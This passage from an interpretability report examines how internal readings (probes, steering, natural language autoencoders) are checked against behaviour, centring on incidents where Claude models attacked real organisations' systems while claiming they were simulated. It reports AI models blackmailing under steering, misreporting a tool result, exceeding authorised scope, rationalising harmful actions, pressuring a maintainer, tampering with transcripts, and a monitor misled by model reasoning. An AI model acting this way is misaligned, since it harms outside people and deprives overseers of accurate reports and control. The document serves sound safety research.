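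The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers changed only the number in the sentence "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. If a fear vector becomes active at a dangerous dose, its activity fits the context.

To see whether the vectors influence anything, the researchers gave Claude pairs of activities and asked which it would prefer. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The researchers used Claude's choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, with higher scores indicating stronger preference. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74).

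The researchers then steered the model on half of the activities and used the other half as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would be chosen about 77% of the time over one it was previously tied with. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed each emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

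That last figure is more persuasive than either of the large shifts, because a general disturbance of the model would not raise and lower preferences in the predicted order. It is weaker evidence that each vector has a separate role, because a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant, which all 35 vectors share to different degrees, could produce the same pattern. The pushes were also large, each half the length of a typical activation.

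A stated preference between two activities is more like a questionnaire answer than an action, and in the risk-taking study answers and actions did not match. The emotion paper also reports effects on behaviour, including how often Claude commits blackmail, cheats on tasks or flatters users. It notes that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and don't by themselves follow any one character's feelings over time, including the assistant's. High activity in the "desperate" vector may therefore reflect a user's eviction notice rather than the assistant's own situation.

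### Predicting which features will matter

Two features can look alike and still have different effects. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two features for green are active on the question "What is the color of grass?" They respond to similar passages and promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other does nothing.

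The feature that affects the answer about grass connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for the numerical colour codes programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. It was also active on the question about grass, but did not affect the answer there.

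To see whether connections help more generally, the researchers put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one had a steering effect on a given prompt. They asked another Claude model, Opus 4.7, to guess which. Its score was

(rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. With only the passages that activate each feature most, which is how researchers usually name features, Opus scored 0.457. That is barely better than guessing. With the connections added it scored 0.381, and the best combination of information gave 0.355. The improvement is modest, ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. But the first number is a warning about every study that selects features by reading their descriptions.

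The researchers also tried the approach on features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. One of the candidate features connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Only steering with the first feature made Haiku commit blackmail. The difference between acting on desperation and discussing it was visible in the connections but not in the passages that activated the features. Deception probes that fire on confessions similarly fail to distinguish doing something from talking about it.

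### A cause and the usual cause

Haiku generally refused to commit blackmail without steering, but did so when researchers strengthened the desperation feature. The experiment shows that this feature can cause Haiku to commit blackmail, but not that desperation is why a model would do so in practice.

Suppose a model declines 1,000 questions, 900 because it doesn't recognise a name and 100 because the request is harmful. Steering with a direction for harm might make it decline every question, even though harm explains only a tenth of its ordinary refusals. To measure that tenth, a researcher would have to return the harm pattern to its normal level in each of the 1,000 refusals and count how many become answers. The count can still be too low. If 50 of the 100 harmful requests also contain an unfamiliar name, the model will still decline those 50 because of the name. Ghosh's small reductions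 could partly reflect such overlaps.

By this standard, removing a pattern when the behaviour arose on its own gives stronger evidence than adding the pattern to produce the behaviour. SHIFT meets the standard for a whole dataset, though on a tiny model, and the Karpathy test meets it for one question. Evidence for the toxic persona feature comes from both adding and subtracting it.

Even a perfect intervention would not show whether a representation was warranted. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features on the question about Michael Jordan, Claude expressed uncertainty about a fact it could otherwise recall. When they suppressed similar features on the question about Karpathy, it stopped giving a made-up answer. The internal change was much the same, and it introduced an error in the first case and removed one in the second only because Jordan did play basketball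 and Karpathy did not write the paper Claude had named.

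## What internal readings showed when Claude models took real systems for simulated ones

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the input and knew the correct answer. An audit of a real model usually starts from odd behaviour that nobody planned, and the investigator has to work out what the model took its situation to be. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words, in two such investigations. The first was the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The second followed incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

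### Unspoken beliefs in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to the conversation, its descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations where the model switched to a different language each time, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the switch and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

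The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong corroboration, because they could easily have found none. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues, which helped it fit the faulty examples but was wrong for ordinary conversations.

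In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A graph of sparse autoencoder features supported the finding that the model had computed and used its own answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the original question onwards and outweighed those for the tool's answer. The graph provides little evidence about whether the model meant to deceive.

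Beliefs about being tested are harder to confirm, because no training file or graph records them. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone in a scenario much like the one that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised as a test. Opus 4.6's written reasoning never mentioned that it might be a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether such readings rise and fall when the model's belief should. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

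- **Tests against real use.** Two of 50 real coding transcripts (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.
- **Steering.** Pushing the activations towards awareness of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and pushing the other way lowered it.
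- **More realistic prompts.** After another Claude model rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests, the rate was lower or unchanged on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is the least informative of the three because it mainly shows that an NLA can read back a direction the researchers added. The other two share a weakness with the evaluation probes Devbunova examined. Tests and real requests differ in layout as well as purpose, and the rewriting changed the layout too. The researchers' grader excluded descriptions that only mentioned a test-like format. But if the verbalizer (the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions) inferred a test from the format, the grader would have counted that as awareness.

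Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the rates are not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in writing, partly because the readings covered only 50 tokens and often missed the short passage where it did so. Even tokens next to such a passage showed no sign of awareness, so a missing signal is poor evidence that the model lacks the belief.

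### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find secret information hidden on a test network. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

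| Model | Harm to real systems | What its reasoning said about them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | They were simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files | They were part of a copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
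| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user records and altered some of them | They were real but part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems it first encountered were simulated, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, the company says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. The assessment adds a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.

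The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Clearer evidence should have stopped Mythos 5 if it misunderstood its situation, but might have changed nothing if its activations contained the information that the systems were real and the model didn't use it.

One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A reading that did not depend on the model's own account would have been valuable.

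### The same evidence in and out of context

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet it had reached was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the actual year.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

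Anthropic concludes that the context biased how the model read the evidence. That is probably right, but the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model was counted only if it raised the subject itself. The separate instances also saw each output without the preceding context, which included the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. The original model had some reason to trust that statement.

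It would also help to know how often separate instances mistake a good simulation's output for real, since cybersecurity exercises are often realistic on purpose. Suppose the instances said "real" for 79% of real outputs and 60% of simulated ones. A single "real" judgement would then favour reality by only 0.79/0.60, or about 1.3 to 1, and should raise a model's estimate that the system is real from 5% to about 6.5%. Many independent outputs would still add up to strong evidence.

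The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%, even though the model had seen more evidence in the meantime that the internet was real. The false statement in the prompt can't explain the decline, because the model had seen it from the start.

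The answers also depended on things unrelated to whether a system is real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the acknowledgment back 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity 7% of the time. At least some of these answers can't have been accurate reports of a stable belief.

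### Signs of doubt in the activations

To look for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not written down, the researchers used NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens. For each word w, the template lens uses an average activation:

t_w = average of h over the places in a text collection where the next word is w

It then measures how strongly a new activation resembles t_w. If the activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", the score for "perhaps" is high, even if the model writes something else. The logit lens has a similar purpose but translates activations through the model's own output layer.

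In sentences that described the environment as simulated, scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such words there. Most of the raised scores need no special explanation, because the control rate was already about 70% as high. The rest could reflect unexpressed doubt about whether the environment was real, but they may have other causes. Sentences that speculate about an environment often contain "probably", so the model may have been representing a plausible next word that it didn't choose. It may also have been unsure whether its next step would work.

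Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions contained a signal that it was real. The researchers counted only cases where the surrounding text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned whether the environment was simulated, because the NLA could have picked up the signal from such text. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one.

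The 19% is hard to interpret for three reasons. First, "real" can mean "working" or "genuine-looking" as well as "outside the simulation". A player in a video game can find a real door among painted ones. Similarly, a description of a "real" payment page may mean only that the page loaded properly.

The verbalizer may also have supplied the word itself. It started as a copy of a language model and sees one activation at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The separate instances of Mythos 5 also saw the outputs without the transcript, and they called 79% of them real. If the activation represented a well-known company's payment page, the verbalizer could have added that the page was real because such pages usually are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation contains, but they think it has less opportunity to do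 so than a model answering a follow-up question with access to the whole transcript.

The 19% also lacks a baseline, and small error rates add up over many readings, as they did for Raghav's probe. Suppose the verbalizer wrongly produced a "this is real" signal at 0.4% of tokens and the researchers read 50 tokens for each action. If the errors were independent, about 18% of actions (1 − 0.996⁵⁰) would contain at least one false signal. The actual error rate could be far lower, but nobody can tell from the 44 cases alone.

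Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives some weight to the agreement between the two tools and the follow-up answers. That seems reasonable, although the tools are not fully independent, because they read activations from the same model in the same run.

### When a description sounds like an accusation

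The researchers also applied NLAs to the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. Some descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing". To avoid relying on a stray phrase, the researchers generated five sets of descriptions for each answer and counted a rationalisation signal as stable if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of the five sets. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%).

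A phrase like this suggests that the model wanted to continue and was inventing reasons. But Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have continued afterwards, so the NLA may have described the text accurately without revealing any motive. "Building a justification" could fairly describe that argument whether or not the model believed it.

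In one comparison, run only on the internal research model, the researchers asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of those 210 answers had a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

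This comparison does not rule out the innocent reading, because an answer that ends with the model stopping contains no argument for continuing. The comparison may also have been too small. If the researchers used only the 15 answers left over from the 225, they had about a 48% chance of finding no signal even if the true rate was the same in both groups. They would have needed more than 60 such answers to get that chance below 5%. A more useful comparison would be with a model that really is in a simulation, correctly argues that it is, and continues. If the NLA also described that as building a justification, the phrase would not be evidence of bad faith.

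### Changing the evidence in the transcript

The researchers used resampling to test whether Mythos 5's beliefs affected its actions. They cut the transcript at one of two points, either when the model was exploring the systems it could reach or when it was about to commit to its plan. They then edited the earlier text and let the model continue for five turns, while another Claude model simulated the results of its actions. Some edits added cues that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, and others added cues that the systems were simulated.

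At the second point, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations when it saw the cues of reality, compared with about 11% otherwise. But it took steps outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations whichever cues it saw. At the first point, it took such steps in 74 to 89% of continuations, and again the cues made no significant difference. In one continuation, the model wrote that the target looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

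The researchers then added a line to a tool output to state plainly that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, Mythos 5 never continued with the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The first result could mean that Mythos 5 represented the systems as probably real but did not use this in deciding what to do. It could also mean that the cues changed what the model wrote more than what it internally assumed. Another version of the experiment gives some support to this second possibility. When the researchers asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the cues of reality raised the share of answers acknowledging this only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping error bars.

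It is also unclear whether the plain statement worked by convincing the model that the system was real or by acting as an instruction. An explicit reminder of which systems were in scope gave no new evidence about whether the system was real. It still stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue.

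A separate investigation reached a similar result after the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, but caused no real harm.

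Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though less strongly. These results, which are based only on behaviour, support the view that Mythos 5 can have the relevant information and not act on it.

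### A belief that was correct in training

One possible source of the mistake is training, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website or application and excused it by pointing out, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

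If so, this would be a clear example of a representation that fits one context and not another. The company has not confirmed it as the cause, and the rate of these episodes fell during Mythos 5's training. The company did find that a version trained on more tasks that reward accepting a legitimate limit reasoned with less bias. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, this version averaged about 2.8, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the earlier version they both came from 5.2. These scores measure what the models wrote. Researchers could also compare the internal representation of "this is simulated" across the three versions, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona feature, to see whether training changed it too.

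### The internal research model

The internal research model is about as capable as Mythos 5 but spent much longer considering whether its surroundings were real. After the machine it was supposed to attack shut down, it reached the internet and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens while running tests. Some of the evidence was mixed, because a few replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage site was missing. The model concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet.

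The model's reading of the evidence was also biased, though less severely. During this period it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate instance labelled 66% of the same evidence as real. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model decided 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

The internal tools found no evidence that this model was hiding doubts or had an unspoken belief that its environment was real, except at one point in the transcript where NLA readings consistently indicated rationalisation. This counts somewhat against the worry that NLAs add "real" to any description of a familiar website, because this model also spent a long time on the real internet while calling it simulated. However, the two models visited different systems, so the comparison is loose. The negative result is also weak evidence because NLAs often missed awareness of being tested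 in Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model stopped when it recognised a real company, but resampling made the stop look more like luck. When the researchers restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

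The model's beliefs about its situation did affect its behaviour, however. The researchers wrote the start of its reasoning and let it continue. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. It backed off 14% of the time after a neutral opening, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. When an added instruction allowed the model to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A false belief about the situation explains more of the harm for this model than for Mythos 5, although the drive to finish the task seems to have helped produce that belief.

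### Real systems and mistaken permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It spent most of its run attacking the intended target, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the website and its users were real. When the researchers asked whether the company was a real business, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, apparently because it assumed the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

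Resampling confirmed that permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than whether the system was real. The table shows how often the model took any action against the company's system after each change to the transcript.

| Change to the transcript | Any action | Altering data, scanning or trying to bypass access controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 69% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% | 16.7% |
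| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Here, the representation that was wrong for its context was "I am allowed to do this". A detector for "this environment is simulated" would not have helped, because it would correctly have given a low score. Fayyazi and colleagues trained their probe to detect something closer to the belief about permission.

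Even then, Opus 4.7 may not have had a settled belief about permission that a probe could read. In the replayed runs, it questioned its authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. The model may have wrongly represented itself as authorised, or it may not have represented the question at all until someone asked. Anthropic's account of this incident relies on the model's reasoning, its answers and resampling, so it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

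### What the internal tools added

Anthropic's main conclusions about bias and recklessness do not depend on the internal readings. The comparison of evidence in and out of context supports the conclusion about bias, and the edited transcripts support the one about recklessness. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. Anthropic concluded that the internal research model's reasoning was biased even though the company's tools found no hidden belief that the environment was real.

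Unlike the other methods, the internal tools could be used to examine the original run without asking the model a question that might change its thinking. Asking Mythos 5 whether a system is real may prompt it to consider the evidence for the first time. If the 44 "this is real" signals are genuine, the information was already present while the model was writing the opposite. A human investigator could also use the signals to choose which actions to examine first.

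To show that the "this is real" signals are genuine, researchers would need comparisons that the assessment does not report. The most obvious is with runs where "this is real" would be false. Anthropic already has such runs, because it built a simulated version of the incident and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, and in three quarters of those harmful runs its reasoning correctly treated the whole environment as simulated. If NLAs also gave a "this is real" signal for about 19% of the harmful actions in these simulated runs, the signal would not indicate whether the model had recognised the real internet.

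A second comparison would apply the NLAs to the edited transcripts. If the signal tracks how the model represents the systems, it should become more common when the researchers add cues that the systems are real, and less common when they add cues that they are simulated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on Opus 4.6 using more realistic prompts. The comparison would also help explain why the cues changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. If the signal changed with the cues, that would suggest that the model represented the evidence but acted the same way anyway, while a flat signal would suggest that its representation of the situation never changed.

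Neither comparison would show that the representation affected the model's actions. To show that, researchers would have to strengthen or remove it at the moments when Mythos 5 decided to continue, with equally strong changes to unrelated concepts as a control. Anthropic's more recent audits have the same gap. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

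## How to check an internal reading against behaviour

Before looking at any activations, an investigator can plan the comparisons missing from Anthropic's incident reports. This makes an internal reading a testable claim. The six steps below apply this method to an invented case.

Ana, a 41-year-old bus driver, is learning English at an evening class. She tells a chatbot that she has driven a bus for fifteen years. Later, in short sentences with several mistakes, she writes that her teacher wants everyone to describe how to make something, and she asks for a recipe for alcoholic cider. The chatbot gives her a recipe for hot spiced apple juice without explaining the change. A probe for "this user is a child" scores 0.9 just before the reply.

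The chatbot may have assumed Ana was a child. Or it may avoid alcohol with every user, or have chosen a recipe that suits a classroom.

### State what the pattern stands for and what the situation warrants

The probe's label is only a hypothesis about what the pattern stands for, so the investigator should write down alternatives, such as "simple English", "school" and "talk about children". Some can be tested immediately. For example, a paediatrician's notes are about children but written by an adult. If the probe scores them as high as messages from real ten-year-olds, the pattern probably stands for the subject of children, and the score is no evidence that the chatbot took Ana for a child.

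The investigator also has to explain why the reading would be wrong here. Ana's fifteen years of driving a bus show that she is an adult, and the chatbot had that information. Without it, "child" might have been a reasonable guess.

### Write down the predictions first

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an AI assistant that would turn questions about a model into testable criteria. One such question is whether the model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. In Ana's case, a criterion could be that requests for cider get an alcohol-free recipe at least 30 percentage points more often when the probe scores above 0.8 than when it scores below 0.2. The investigator should also name a response that should stay the same, such as directions to the bus station.

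Someone can explain almost any answer afterwards as consistent with the internal reading. If the chatbot had given Ana her cider recipe, someone could still argue that it represented her as a child but didn't use that information. Searching the answers for any difference at all is also risky, because enough comparisons will produce some differences by chance, as happened with the dead salmon.

As in pre-action tests, the score has to come from before the reply, because a later score might reflect the apple juice in the reply. If alcohol-free recipes are equally common at high and low scores, the prediction has failed. The chatbot might still represent Ana as a child, but the investigator has no evidence that this affects its recipes.

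### Vary the situation in matched pairs

A pattern for childhood that simple English wrongly activates is hard to distinguish from a pattern for simple English. Both are active in Ana's conversation, but only the first is wrong there. The investigator therefore needs messages on which the explanations predict different scores:

| Version of the message | Pattern for childhood, misled by simple English | Pattern for simple English | Pattern for school |
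|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's original | High | High | High |
| Ana's original plus "I am 41 years old" | Lower | High | High |
| Fluent message from a ten-year-old who gives their age and doesn't mention school | High | Low | Low |
| Ana's request in fluent English | Low | Low | High |

The second and third rows matter most. If the score stays at 0.9 after Ana gives her age and is low for the fluent ten-year-old, the investigator should drop the claim about childhood. If the score falls in the second row, the recipes should change too. An alcohol-free recipe in every row would suggest that the chatbot avoids alcohol with everyone.

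One set of messages is not enough, because any rewrite changes several things at once. The investigator would need many sets, with different drinks and different jobs.

### Change the pattern inside the model

Anthropic researchers combined matched pairs with steering in a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and paired each question with a statement describing the user's intent to do harm. Claude answered every question correctly without the statement but only 48.1% correctly with it. That is about the score guessing would give, so the answers alone could not show whether Claude still represented the facts correctly.

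The researchers found a refusal feature that, together with features for detecting harm, turned the model's attention away from the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Guessing is very unlikely to produce that result, so the model must still have had access to most of the correct answers.

In Ana's case, the investigator would lower the childhood pattern to its level in the fluent version and generate the reply many times. As controls, they would make equally large changes along random directions and along directions for unrelated facts about a user, such as their home town. If the controls bring back the cider recipe as often as lowering the childhood pattern does, the effect isn't specific to childhood. If none of the changes bring it back, the pattern may not matter, although the same information could affect the reply by another route.

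Natural language autoencoders offer another way to make the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation before the second line of a couplet and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. An investigator could replace "child" with "adult" in the same way, but one failed edit would be weak evidence against the reading.

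### Compare with a monitor that reads only the text

The investigator may not need the activations to detect the problem. A second language model could read the conversation and judge whether the chatbot is treating Ana as a child. The investigator should also train a simple text classifier on the same labels as the probe, because Raghav's classifier did about as well as the probe in the Qwen tests. If the text monitors catch as many cases as the probe with as few false alarms, the probe may still be right about what the chatbot represents, but it doesn't improve detection, except perhaps by using less compute.

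The most useful conversations are those on which the monitors disagree. Suppose that in 60 conversations only the probe indicates that the chatbot has mistaken an adult for a child, and each user then asks for a film to watch. If the chatbot recommends children's films in 45 of its replies, that is good evidence that the probe detected something the text did not show. If it recommends them in only three, either the probe was wrong in most of these conversations or the representation had little effect on the replies.

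A transcript can also be unreliable. According to Goodfire, in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

### Test in new settings

The investigator should then test the probe, without changing it or its cutoff, on conversations unlike any used so far. These could include questions about loans or horror films, messages from adults with dyslexia, and conversations in other languages. If the probe's score predicts how the chatbot answers about cider but not about loans, the investigator should limit the claim to recipes. The test should be repeated on each new version of the chatbot, because further training can change what a direction represents.

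Understanding what a probe reads doesn't guarantee that it will work on unfamiliar data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind expected a probe built from a few interpretable sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on such data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not.

### What one alarm is worth

In Ana's case, somebody had already noticed an odd reply. Monitoring all of a model's traffic is harder, because almost all of it is harmless. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false positive rate).

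true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

This is still a very good filter. Reviewers would read 10,094 responses instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. At five minutes each, that would take about 840 hours instead of 83,000. A flagged response is 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random.

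An alarm proves almost nothing, since more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would take more than 30,000 independent harmless responses without a single false alarm. Most of the probe tests described earlier in this report used far fewer.

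A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a text monitor with the same error rates checks every response the probe flags. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 47% of the remaining alarms are right. But the monitors might share some mistakes, such as flagging honest confessions. If the text monitor repeated half of the probe's false alarms, fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be right.

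Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when a monitor checks many transcripts. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of those would raise about 4.8 million false alarms.

The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because researchers can measure recall only on kinds of deception they already know about. In the example, only five deceptive responses go undetected, but that figure depends on the 95% recall. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

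### Evidence that would persuade other people

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give an internal reading when there is no evidence of bad behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such a reading would rarely be enough to make a company withdraw a model. For example, a tool for reading activations might indicate that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. According to the post, people would be unlikely to take drastic action if they couldn't see how the harm would come about, even after an explanation, however well tested the tool was. The post makes the same prediction about a deception probe that fires more when researchers give a model a fake chance to escape.

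According to the post, internal tools still have several uses. They could lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. They could support one explanation of an act of sabotage over another, or prompt staff to take more precautions. A company could also commit in advance to act on a certain result. However, the post warns that searching hard enough for bad behaviour might make any model look misaligned.

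It also makes an exception for internal evidence that behaviour supports fairly directly, such as when researchers decode malign reasoning from the activations and it predicts what the model does. The six steps above are meant to produce such evidence.

Redwood Research is probably right about what would persuade a company, and the base rates give outsiders a good reason to be sceptical. But what is happening inside the model is a separate question. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. The computation need not be observable, and it counts as misaligned even if the output looks harmless.

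Anthropic's interpretability team emphasises detection. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that improving and using monitors that read activations has become more urgent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

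Internal monitors are urgently needed, but the team considers current methods too unreliable to be the main defence, according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Lindsey's update. The team still finds them useful for catching problems that other monitoring misses, which fits the filter in the example. Lindsey and Redwood Research disagree in practice about which tools to build. Redwood Research is less enthusiastic about detectors that don't help find inputs that make the model behave badly, unless they are robust and inexpensive enough for developers to test their fixes against. Lindsey wants monitors that can catch problems the text doesn't show.

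### Judging a tool by what it helps people do

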